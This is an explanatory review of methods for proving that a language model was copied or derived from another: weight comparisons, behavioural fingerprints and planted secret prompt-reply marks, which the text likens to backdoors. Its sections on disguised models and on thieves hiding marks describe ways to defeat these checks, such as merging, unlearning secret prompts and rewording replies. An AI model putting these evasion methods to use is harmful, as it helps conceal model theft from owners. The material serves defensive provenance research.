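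MDIR also allows for a thief who has reordered the coordinates. It searches for the reordering P closest to the estimated rotation Ũ, and measures their closeness by the trace of PŨᵀ, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For a model with n coordinates, a perfect match has a trace of n. The p-value is approximately

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where c is the trace. The exponential is the approximate probability that one particular reordering would fit this well by chance, and n! allows for the search through every possible reordering.

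Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the model a different vocabulary and trained it with new embeddings that started at zero. The model has 896 coordinates, so the trace has to exceed about 102 before the formula gives a p-value below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens the trace was 94.5, which was not a significant match, but after 3.3 billion it was 179.6 and the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Training had brought the new embeddings into line with the old coordinates, which the other layers still used.

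Adding noise was not an effective disguise either. Noise as large as the embedding weights reduced Llama 3.2 3B's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but reduced the trace by less than 1%.

These tiny p-values are correct only if the estimated rotation between unrelated models is completely random. If it is only roughly random, the conclusion could still be right, because the gap between related and unrelated models is very large.

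### Results on LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues' LeaFBench is a collection of 149 models based on seven originals, which have between 1.1 billion and 14 billion weights. Thirteen of the models serve as possible sources, and each is compared with all 149, for a total of 1,937 comparisons. The first trial covered eight methods, four with access to the weights and four that could only query the models. Zhang and Goldstein later added MDIR.

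| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Embeddings, after estimating a rotation | 1.000 | 100% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Spread of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Statistics of the model's gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
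| Four methods with query access | Replies to prompts | 0.58–0.71 | 23–36% |

Methods that read the weights directly did best. HuRef and the method of Yoon and colleagues separated derivatives from independent models perfectly for every source except TinyLlama, the smallest, where their AUCs were 0.937 and 0.877 respectively. MDIR's classifications were the same for any p-value threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵. Yoon and colleagues' method took less than 50 seconds to process four models on two consumer graphics cards.

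The false positive rates are less well established than the number of comparisons suggests. Seven original models form only 21 pairs, and most comparisons between independent models repeat one of these pairs with different derivatives. A perfect score on LeaFBench therefore cannot show that a method would raise no false alarms in a search through thousands of separately trained models. MDIR and the shuffling test have an advantage because they calculate the probability of a chance match instead of estimating it from a few examples.

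The small size of the models is less of a concern for MDIR, because a chance match becomes less likely as the number of coordinates grows. Larger models should therefore be easier to tell apart. Zhang and Goldstein also tested 25 other models, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, and found all the known family relationships. However, LeaFBench's seven originals are all text models, so its scores provide little evidence about models that also process images or sound.

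### Deliberately disguised models

LeaFBench mostly covers ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. Its two adversarial tests reword the prompts or add noise to the output, and neither changes the weights. The near-perfect scores therefore show that investigators can recognise an adapted copy, but not necessarily one that a capable thief has tried to hide.

Some researchers have tested their own methods against a thief who knows exactly how the test works. Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to move its fingerprint away from the original's. The copy had become much worse at predicting text before the distance between the fingerprints reached 17, still well below the threshold of 24. Their attempt to make the copy resemble Qwen2.5 failed in a similar way. But they tried only a few ways of training against the test.

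Zhu and colleagues simulated a thief who replaces parts of the model. They replaced one of the 32 feed-forward layers in Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, with a randomly initialised layer twice as wide, which they trained to reproduce the original layer's output. They repeated this for each layer. The matching test still linked every replacement to the corresponding layer of Llama 2, with extremely small p-values. Since only one layer changed at a time, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a thief replaced them all.

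Other disguises do defeat particular tests. Zhu and colleagues found changes that leave a model's output intact but defeat HuRef. Zhang and Goldstein say that some combinations of changes might escape MDIR, and an arbitrary rotation is a difficult case for its p-value because it need not be close to any reordering. Rotation does not affect the matching test, because rotating the vector that enters a layer leaves the activity of the layer's hidden units unchanged. SELF's singular values are also unaffected. An investigator should therefore use several tests that rely on different parts of the model, and not treat one negative result as proof that the model is independent.

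### What a match identifies

A match between weights shows common descent, but not which model came first. Neither Zhu and colleagues' tests nor MDIR can distinguish a copy of the owner's model from a model that shares an ancestor with it. An owner who built on a public model would therefore need to find similarities between their model and the suspect one that come from their own changes to the public model, or use other evidence such as dated training records.

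A weight match may also point to an owner other than the one alleging theft. DeepSeek trained several small models on the output of its larger model R1, starting from the weights of Qwen and Llama models. Three of these small models had SELF distances of less than 5 from the models that supplied their weights. A weight test therefore identifies them as derivatives of Qwen or Llama, even though they learned much of their reasoning from R1.

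## Can a stolen model be recognised from its answers alone?

A thief who wants to make money from a stolen model will usually rent it out as an online service and keep the weights private, because publishing them would let competitors use the model for free and let the owner examine it. The owner can then only send queries to the service and read the replies. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that the operator of such a service also controls the system prompt, the sampling settings and the format of the replies.

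Tests that rely on a model's answers alone are much weaker, as the LeaFBench results showed. The methods that do better use information only the owner has, such as the original model's probabilities or the order of its training data.

### Comparing replies

An investigator using a behavioural fingerprint chooses prompts, reduces the replies to features a program can compare, and measures how closely the suspect's features match those of the owner's model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes LLMmap as training a classifier on replies to knowledge questions, safety-related requests and prompts in mixed languages. Model equality testing collects many replies to the same requests from both models and compares their distributions. At a 1% false positive rate, LLMmap detected 25% of the derivatives on LeaFBench and model equality testing detected 33%.

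Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that the way a model's replies change when the prompt changes reveals more about its weights than the replies themselves do. Their method, ZeroPrint, starts with two requests to complete a piece of code and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. It collects 20 replies to each of the ten prompts and converts all the text into vectors. The model's fingerprint is a matrix, estimated from these vectors, that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the reply. ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and caught 36.6% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate.

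Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, raised these figures to 0.776 and 40.3% with the same number of replies. They swap neighbouring letters in five words of a prompt and record how the average reply changes. They then subtract the model's average change across all prompts and compare the remainder with the other model's for the same misspellings. When they paired the changes at random, the AUC fell to 0.494, so the method relies on how a model reacts to each particular misspelling.

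Other methods use prompts tailored to the owner's model. Wu and colleagues take a multiple-choice question, pick an answer that the owner's model is unlikely to give, and search for extra text that makes the model choose it. A derivative will often switch to the same wrong answer, while an independent model usually won't. The suspect's score is the share of prompts on which it gives the answer the researchers picked.

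This method had an average AUC of 0.986 across four model families. However, ZeroPrint scored 0.913 in the same trial, far above its 0.720 on LeaFBench, so the trial was probably easier than LeaFBench. The method also depends on the thief not recognising the prompts, and text produced by this kind of search tends to look like gibberish.

### Why the signal blurs

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different reply every time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. ZeroPrint's AUC was only 0.607 with one reply to each prompt. Collecting more replies raised it, but the gains levelled off at about 20 per prompt. This variation is a bigger problem with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, because an early difference can change everything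 that follows.

Averaging many replies doesn't help distinguish a copy from an independent model if the two behave alike. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues compared Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, with one that its developers had trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models' outputs had a similarity of 0.798, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its fine-tuned versions had a similarity of only 0.771. A test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena would have given the independent pair a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly suggesting copying.

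System prompts and retrieved documents also change the replies. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether companies that resell access to AI models provide the model they advertise. They ran five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and retrieval. In 30 trials where the model was the advertised one, model equality testing wrongly reported a different model 29 times, ZeroPrint 23 times and LLMmap 19 times. In a theft investigation, an error of this kind would mean missing a stolen copy.

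Yet when Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to a DeepSeek reasoning model in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, LLMmap and ZeroPrint ranked every altered version as more similar to the original than any independent model. The two results are compatible because a new system prompt can change a model's replies enough to fail a test for identity while leaving them closer to the original's than an unrelated model's replies are. An owner should therefore compare the suspect with a range of independent models and not expect an exact match.

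Fang and colleagues' own test uses obscure factual questions that a model repeatedly answers the same way, often wrongly. It made no errors in the 30 trials and detected all 60 cases in which they substituted another model. One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. The test is designed to confirm that a service runs a particular model, so fine-tuning that changed the answers could make a stolen copy look like a different model.

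In a check of 28 real services offered by resellers, seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. An investigator therefore can't rely on a service's own description of what it runs. An operator can also split requests between a stolen model and others, which would weaken any fingerprint because only some of the replies would come from the stolen model.

### Scoring replies with the owner's model

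Yang and colleagues account for the randomness of a suspect model's replies by measuring how likely the owner's model would have been to write them. Their method, TOPF, feeds each reply to the owner's model and several public reference models, and records the probability each model assigns to every token. The investigator runs these scoring models, so the method needs only text from the suspect model.

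In one experiment, the owner's model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave the tokens in its own replies an average probability 0.126 higher than the best-matching reference model did. The gap was 0.108 for replies from a quantised copy and 0.063 for replies from fine-tuned copies. For replies from independent models it was −0.045, meaning that a reference model predicted them better than the owner's model did.

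TOPF uses the whole pattern of probabilities, not just the average. With three reference models, each reply becomes a table with four rows, one for each scoring model, and up to 1,024 columns, one for each token. A small neural network converts the table into a vector. TOPF trains this network on 6,000 replies from the owner's model and the reference models, so that replies from the same model get similar vectors. It then averages each model's vectors to find that model's centre, c.

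To test a suspect, they average the vectors for its replies to 20 ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks. They compare this average, z, with the centres:

p = exp(κ · sim(z, c_owner)) / Σ exp(κ · sim(z, c_m))

score = p × sim(z, c_owner)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The sum covers the owner's model and all the reference models, and κ sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. Suppose κ is 10 and the suspect has a similarity of 0.9 to the owner's model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the reference models. Then p is 0.93 and the score is 0.84. If the suspect had a similarity of 0.9 to all four models, p would be 0.25 and the score only about 0.23. A suspect therefore can't get a high score just by writing the way most models do.

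Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on three reasoning models and three standard ones:

| Owner's model | TOPF | Best other method using only replies | HuRef, using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 88.9% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 90.2% | 70.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 73.7% | 90.3% |
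| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 50.7% | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% | 69.3% | 89.3% |

The figures are true positive rates at a 3% false positive rate. TOPF did about as well as HuRef on most of the models but missed nearly half the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B. Results for one model may not carry over to another, so an owner should first try the test on known derivatives of their own model.

Merging was a more serious weakness. For the DeepSeek model, TOPF ranked every fine-tuned and quantised version above all the independent models, but ranked the one merged version below most of them, with an AUC of 0.114. LLMmap did worse on the merged version, at 0.057, although model equality testing scored 0.957. Merging needs no training, so a derivative can escape detection this way with little compute, even when its developer isn't trying to hide anything.

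The derivatives in these trials were mostly ordinary public models. Yang and colleagues leave for future work the case of thieves who adapt to the test. They recommend using TOPF as supporting evidence, not as definitive proof.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test produces a true p-value. It relies on models memorising examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain beneath the new.

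The owner takes a random sample of training examples and finds the probability that the suspect model gives to each one. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the owner divides each probability by the one from an independent reference model. The owner then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between these ratios and the examples' positions in the training order. A positive correlation means that the suspect tends to give relatively higher probabilities to examples that came later in the owner's training run.

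Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. A model with no connection to the owner's training run can't reflect that order, even if it learned from exactly the same texts, so any correlation must be due to chance. For n examples, the owner can convert r into a p-value using the statistic

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. If the correlation is 0.02, then 1,000 examples give t = 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.26, which is no evidence, while 100,000 examples give t = 6.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

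The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training records. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The fine-tuning that hid the origin of the three models with the highest p-values had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. A Pythia model widely used in research matched the training order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

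The method works for any training phase in which the data were shuffled, so an owner who built on a public model can use the order of the data in their own later training. This could distinguish a copy of the owner's model from another model built on the same public one, which the weight tests could not do. However, a short phase provides fewer examples and therefore weaker evidence.

The test is demanding because the owner must have kept a record of the training order, and anyone who wants to check the result must see at least part of it. Developers may be unwilling to reveal their data for legal or commercial reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

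The owner also needs the suspect's probabilities for text the owner chooses, which many services don't provide. The researchers showed that replies can substitute for them. They gave OLMo-7B the first 16 tokens of each training example and checked whether the next token it produced matched the example. With three million examples and one attempt at each, the p-value was 0.00016. But OLMo-7B continues whatever text it receives, whereas a chatbot might comment on it. An operator could also easily notice millions of strange requests from one customer.

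### Checking one suspect and searching for an unknown one

Suppose that 10,000 online services run language models and 10 of them use derivatives of the owner's model. The owner tests them all with a method that performs roughly as well as ZeroPrint, detecting 36% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. The test flags 3 or 4 of the 10 services that use derivatives and about 100 of the 9,990 others, so only about one in 29 flagged services uses a derivative.

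The same test is much more informative about a single model when there is already good reason to suspect it. Suppose other evidence, such as a former employee's unexplained downloads, makes theft as likely as not. Out of 200 such cases, 100 would involve derivatives, and the test would flag 36 of them. It would also flag one of the 100 innocent models. A positive result would raise the probability of copying from 50% to about 97%. A negative result would lower it only to about 39%, because the test misses most derivatives.

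The 100 false alarms are only an average. Many services run the same popular open models, so a test that mistook one of these for a derivative would flag every service using it. A search might produce hardly any false alarms if the test handled the popular models correctly. Investigators could reduce the risk of mass false alarms by checking their method against those models before they begin the search.

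Lowering the false positive rate would make a wide search more practical but would cost more. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that enough queries for a p-value below 0.001 would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Testing all 10,000 services would cost about $1.8 million and still produce about 10 false alarms. Using the cheaper test first and retesting only the 104 or so flagged services would cost about $19,000 and would probably leave no false alarms, but it could not find the derivatives that the first test missed.

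### Models that outsiders cannot query

None of these tests works if the thief runs the model privately, as a government might to analyse intelligence or a company might to write internal software. The owner may still see some of the model's output, for example if the thief uses the model to run social media accounts.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone. One of their methods counts the short phrases that the text shares with the owner's training data and checks whether more of them come from data used late in training. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. Most social media accounts produce far less text than this, so the researchers suggest that the method might instead help an owner estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from their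 model.

Another approach needs much less text but more computing power. The owner repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. With 640 tokens from a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

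Fine-tuning weakened this approach considerably. For the tiny models, it stopped working reliably once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned on just 1% as much data as the original training used, even with 32,000 tokens of text to examine.

Someone who can observe a model's network traffic may be able to identify the model even when the traffic is encrypted. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as they generate it, and encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of the pieces. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. A classifier identified the models from their traffic patterns alone with an average accuracy of 97.7%.

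The classifier had to distinguish between only ten models, and was trained on labelled recordings of each. An owner could record their own model, but a thief's hardware and software would probably produce different timings. The classifier also treats a fine-tuned model and its original as different models, while the owner needs to recognise them as related. The owner would also need access to the network between the thief's computers and their users, as an internet provider has.

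Timing can also reveal a model's approximate size. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, combined the delay before a reply begins with the token probabilities that some services report. Across 32 open models, they estimated the length of the internal vector with an average error of 23%. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and weights were off by about 53% on average.

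This method of estimating a model's dimensions requires query access and, for models with billions of weights, more than 200 billion tokens. If the estimate differed greatly from the dimensions of the owner's model, that would be a reason to doubt that the suspect was an unmodified copy, but a close match would be very weak evidence of copying because many independent models have similar dimensions.

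## Do identifying marks planted before a theft survive it?

A model's ordinary answers are weak evidence of where it came from, but its owner can plant a mark in advance that independent models are unlikely to show. These marks usually survive quantisation and often survive fine-tuning. Most fail if the thief controls the service and tries to suppress them.

### Secret replies and hidden patterns

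The most common kind of planted mark is a secret prompt paired with a secret reply. The owner writes a set of these pairs and fine-tunes the model until it gives each reply reliably. The owner usually mixes in ordinary prompts with the model's normal replies to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, and attackers use the same technique to make a model misbehave on command.

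An owner can also train a model to write with a statistical pattern only when the prompt belongs to a chosen domain, such as French, as Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) do in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. In a design of this type described by Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, the owner secretly and randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division for each token. The model learns to follow each token with one of its green tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but the owner can detect it by counting green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens from an unmarked model should include about 100 green ones, and the chance of 130 or more is less than one in 50,000.

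### How Chain & Hash ties replies to prompts

An owner who produces a secret pair only after finding a suspect model proves little, because they could have chosen the pair to fit the model's existing outputs. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a method that limits the owner's freedom to choose by using a hash function to select the replies. Russinovich and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

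The owner first writes ten questions, which can be strings of ten random tokens or sensible questions that people rarely ask. The owner also prepares a numbered list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

Next, the owner computes a hash of each question combined with the full lists of questions and replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the reply. If the last byte for the first question is 17, its secret reply is number 17 on the list. Changing one word in any question changes all ten hashes, so nobody can adjust one pair without affecting the others. This linked set of questions is called the "chain".

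The owner then fine-tunes the model on the ten pairs. A thief might add a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, so the training presents each question under many system prompts. It also puts two to five random tokens before and after the question, which helps the mark survive later fine-tuning. A second part of the training penalises changes in the model's replies to ordinary questions. Training stops when the model gives every secret reply with at least 90% probability. Training took between 8 minutes and about 10 hours on eight processors, depending on the model and the kind of question. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, although one model's score on maths problems fell by 6%.

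To test a suspect model, the owner asks the ten questions and counts the replies that begin with the assigned words. Two matches are enough. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave an assigned reply less than once in 1,000 times. Taking p = 0.001 and treating the questions as independent, the probability of a chance match is

P(2 or more matches) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ ≈ 0.0000448

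or about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each secret reply 90% of the time passes with a probability above 0.9999. Even a search through 10,000 independent services would produce only 0.45 false alarms on average.

The result depends heavily on p. If an unmarked model had a 1 in 256 chance of giving each assigned reply, the false positive rate would be about one in 1,500. The questions may also not be independent. The hash has roughly a one-in-six chance of assigning the same reply to two of the ten, and a model that opened every answer with that phrase would then pass. An owner can check for duplicate replies before training.

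### Thousands of marks in one model

Training a model to give random replies to ordinary questions starts to damage it after a few hundred pairs, because it has to learn answers it would almost never give. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose replies that are unusual but sensible. For each secret prompt, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top ones that together account for 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. Before training, the model would have given this reply 1.4% of the time on average. The researchers planted 24,576 such marks in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss in benchmark scores.

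The drawback is that an unrelated model is more likely to give a sensible reply by chance. If the owner picks each reply from k candidates, plants M marks and requires m matches, then

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, six matches out of 10 give a limit of 24%, which is too high to be useful as evidence. Sixty matches out of 100 give a limit of less than one in a million. Each mark is weaker than a Chain & Hash pair, but an owner can use many more of them.

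Having many marks also lets an owner trace a leaked model to a particular recipient's copy. The owner gives each recipient a copy with a different set of marks, then checks which set the leaked copy contains. When Mistral's model leaked through a business partner in 2024, marks like these could have shown whose copy it was. Such marks can't prove that a recipient leaked the model, since an outsider might have stolen the recipient's copy.

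Recipients can try to defeat this by pooling their copies. If the copies answer a prompt differently, the prompt may be a mark, and the group can make the model refuse to answer it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore make the sets overlap by putting each mark into each copy with a fixed probability. In one experiment with 2,048 copies, this probability was 0.243. With 2,048 marks in total, each copy has about 500, and any three copies share about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). Three colluders can't find those 29 by comparing their copies, because all three give the same answers. An innocent recipient's copy contains only about 7 of the 29.

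With more than 2,048 marks, this approach identified a colluder almost every time. It can only be relied on to find one member of the group, and the number of marks it needs rises steeply with the group's size. The researchers expect groups to stay small, because running several copies for every prompt multiplies the cost. They leave colluders who also fine-tune their copies to future work.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

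Quantisation does little harm to most planted marks. When Russinovich and colleagues stored their marked models' weights in 8 bits, the probability of the secret replies fell by less than 2.5%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), whose method turns a written prompt into the weights that carry a mark, also reports that its marks survived quantisation.

Fine-tuning has more varied effects. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 example instructions. Over 60% of the marks survived when they had planted 8,192, and 77% survived when they had planted 1,024. Letting the planting change the model more raised the latter figure to 97%, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

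Researchers disagree about whether Chain & Hash marks survive further training. Russinovich and colleagues trained a marked Llama 3 8B on Alpaca for three passes through the data and could still verify the marks easily. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data for two passes and found that none of the marks worked. In all, they trained three models on each of three datasets. No marks survived in eight of the nine combinations, and 10% survived in the ninth.

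Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measure survival. Russinovich and colleagues report how many trials an owner needs for a 99% chance of seeing two different secret replies. After fine-tuning, their worst results were 25 trials for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and 270 for the base version. If a trial means asking all ten questions once, and all ten are equally likely to work, 25 trials correspond to a success rate of about 3% per question and 270 trials to about 0.3%, compared with about 30% for two trials. Marks as weak as those in the worst results could easily score 0% in a test that asks each question once.

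Repeating the questions also makes a match less convincing. If an independent model has a 0.1% chance of giving the secret reply each time, it has a 2.4% chance of matching on at least two of the ten questions when each is asked 25 times, and a 72% chance when each is asked 270 times. An owner who needs many attempts should therefore require more than two matches.

Measurement can't explain everything, because Russinovich and colleagues needed only one or two trials for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on Alpaca when the questions were random tokens. They also let the owner adjust the format of the prompts after fine-tuning, which may have helped. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues got a result in between. They planted 1,024 marks that paired English prompts with random replies, a design they took from earlier schemes including Chain & Hash. Either 9% or 40% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, depending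 on how they trained the marks. The planting method evidently matters a great deal, so owners should test whether their own marks last rather than rely on published figures.

Xu, Tian and colleagues' own method, KinGuard, plants knowledge instead of fixed replies. They invented six people in two families and trained the model on more than 300 short texts about them. To test a suspect model, the owner supplies the first half of each text and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the second half. The owner repeats this with texts that were not part of the mark. The score is an AUC comparing the two sets, so 0.5 means that the model completes the texts about the families no better than the others.

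KinGuard's scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. An unmarked model scored 0.55, so 0.62 is weak evidence that the mark survived. It is also not directly comparable with Chain & Hash's 0%, which is the share of secret replies that still worked. When the researchers merged a marked Llama 2 with a maths model, the Chain & Hash marks soon disappeared, while KinGuard's score stayed close to 1.

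### A thief who tries to hide the mark

Ordinary modifications weaken a mark by accident, but Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied an operator who deliberately tries to suppress it. They tested ten schemes on Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Two of the schemes search for a model's natural quirks instead of planting marks. In the main results, verification failed for every mark in eight schemes, for 94% of marks in another and for 65% in the last. The models generally kept at least 90% of their performance on four benchmarks.

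The researchers trace these failures to four weaknesses:

- **Exact replies.** Many schemes look for particular words, so a small change to the reply can defeat the check.
- **Overconfidence.** A model is much surer of a memorised reply than of an ordinary one, which makes the reply stand out to anyone who can see the model's probabilities.
- **Unnatural prompts.** Some schemes use prompts that look like gibberish, which an operator can recognise and refuse.
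- **Statistical signatures.** A hidden pattern can leak into replies on other subjects, where a thief can learn it. In one test, about 35% of texts from outside the chosen subject clearly showed the pattern.

The model's overconfidence in the reply is especially hard to fix. An owner can train the mark less intensively to reduce it, but fine-tuning then erases the mark more easily.

The failure rates are for individual marks, and an owner can combine the marks that survive as evidence. All of Chain & Hash's marks failed when the check required a reply to begin with the secret words. When the check accepted those words anywhere in the reply, 95% of 128 marks failed, which leaves about six. If an independent model had a 0.1% chance of matching on each question, it would match about 0.1 of the 128 on average. The looser check makes accidental matches more likely, so an owner would have to measure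 that chance again, but six matches could still be good evidence.

The scheme with a 65% failure rate hid a statistical pattern in replies to health questions. About 35 of every 100 replies still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one expected by chance. Nasery, Contente and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could strengthen the case by sending more queries. The operator might then notice which subject the owner keeps asking about and block questions about it.

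The thief in these tests has the weights, controls the service and knows how the marking scheme works, but does not know the owner's random choices. The researchers also assume the thief has no other model of equal quality. A thief who had one could use it to rewrite every reply, but would then have little use for the stolen model. A slightly weaker model might still be good enough for rewriting. When Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reword a marked model's replies, two of the ten secret replies survived, just enough to meet their threshold. If each reply had a 20% chance of surviving, the test would succeed only 62% of the time.

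Nasery, Contente and colleagues mainly tested chatbots, not reasoning models or models that use tools. They also considered only owners with query access. Keeping a mark out of a service's replies does not disguise the underlying model's weights, so an owner who gained access to those weights could still compare them directly with their own.

### Using a mark gives it away

An owner can test a suspect service only by sending it secret prompts, which the operator can record. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, point out that an owner who goes to court would have to present at least one prompt and its reply, possibly in front of the thief. Anyone who learns the pair can block the prompt, train the model to forget the reply, or share the pair with other thieves. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume, in the worst case, that a mark becomes public once they have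 tested it.

Wu and colleagues simulated a leak of this kind by giving a thief half of the secret prompts. Enough further training disabled the leaked prompts entirely but did not reliably suppress the others. An owner can therefore keep some marks in reserve. A model with 8,192 marks would allow 81 tests of 100 marks each.

Chain & Hash uses up its marks faster. Each reply depends on the full list of ten questions, so an owner has to reveal all ten to prove that the hash determined any one reply. An owner who expects several disputes would need to plant several chains.

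### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal so that a few disclosed pairs would be little use to a thief. A registration authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits (about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values) and uses it to generate a small network called an encoder. The encoder turns an ordinary sentence into a string of hexadecimal digits, and the owner trains the model to turn the string back into the sentence. The key and the encoder stay outside the model, so a thief who copies the weights does not get them.

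To test a suspect model, a judge encodes a registered sentence and sends it to the service. The model has learned to reply in an error-correcting code, which adds extra symbols so that the judge can recover the sentence even if the operator has altered part of the reply. For example, a code that uses 40 symbols to carry 20 can repair up to 10 altered symbols. The judge then measures how similar the recovered sentence is to the original, without requiring an exact match. In the next dispute, the judge uses a different sentence.

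*iSeal* reports a 100% success rate in detecting its mark on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten kinds of attack. In repeated trials of attacks meant to make four of the models unlearn the mark, the detection rate averaged 99.8%. Adding the mark hurt some models' performance more than others. Llama 2 13B's score on a set of language tasks fell from 60% to 59%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 64% to 55%.

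The scheme relies on a trustworthy judge and registration authority, since both handle secret material. It also needs the service to answer strings of hexadecimal digits. Few customers send these, so an operator could refuse them and affect few customers. The security argument covers only a limited number of disclosed pairs, and a thief who collected many might learn more.

### Marks in ordinary conversation

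In other designs, the owner's questions are meant to look normal. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses prompts that mix languages and are meant to resemble natural text. It assumes the thief may know a mark exists but not what form it takes. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested against a more capable thief, who knew how the scheme worked. Gloaguen and colleagues' hidden pattern needs no special prompts, because an owner who has marked a model's French can ask it anything in French.

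Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, place the mark in the way a model expresses its conclusions. To mark a model with their method, PROSE, the owner chooses a subject, such as maths, and a private set of sentence structures, which might include a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The owner then trains the model to use these structures when it finishes an answer on that subject. The structures can survive rewording because they describe how ideas are connected, not which words express them.

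To test a suspect model, the owner asks 100 new questions and counts the conclusions that have one of the private structures. Based on trials with unmarked models, Sun and colleagues assume that this happens by chance in at most 2.95% of replies. They want a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count is likely to stray from its average, gives a threshold of

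100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5

They round this up to 22 and require more than 22 matches. Marked models passed in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and no unmarked model passed. The conditions included fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and altered replies.

PROSE assumes that the thief knows the general method and can edit the replies, but does not have the private structures, the test questions or the detection settings. These assumptions do not cover a thief who works out the structures by studying the model's answers.

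## What can be traced when a model's abilities are copied without its weights?

A company can copy much of what a rival's model does, without using its weights, by training another model on its replies. This is called distillation. The rival's model is the teacher, and the model trained on its replies is the student. If the teacher answers a maths problem with a page of working, the student takes the problem and part of the working as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. After enough examples, the student often works through new problems the way the teacher does.

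The student model learns only from the teacher's text, so a test that compares their weights finds no link between them. At most, the test identifies the model whose weights the student started from, as SELF did with DeepSeek's small models.

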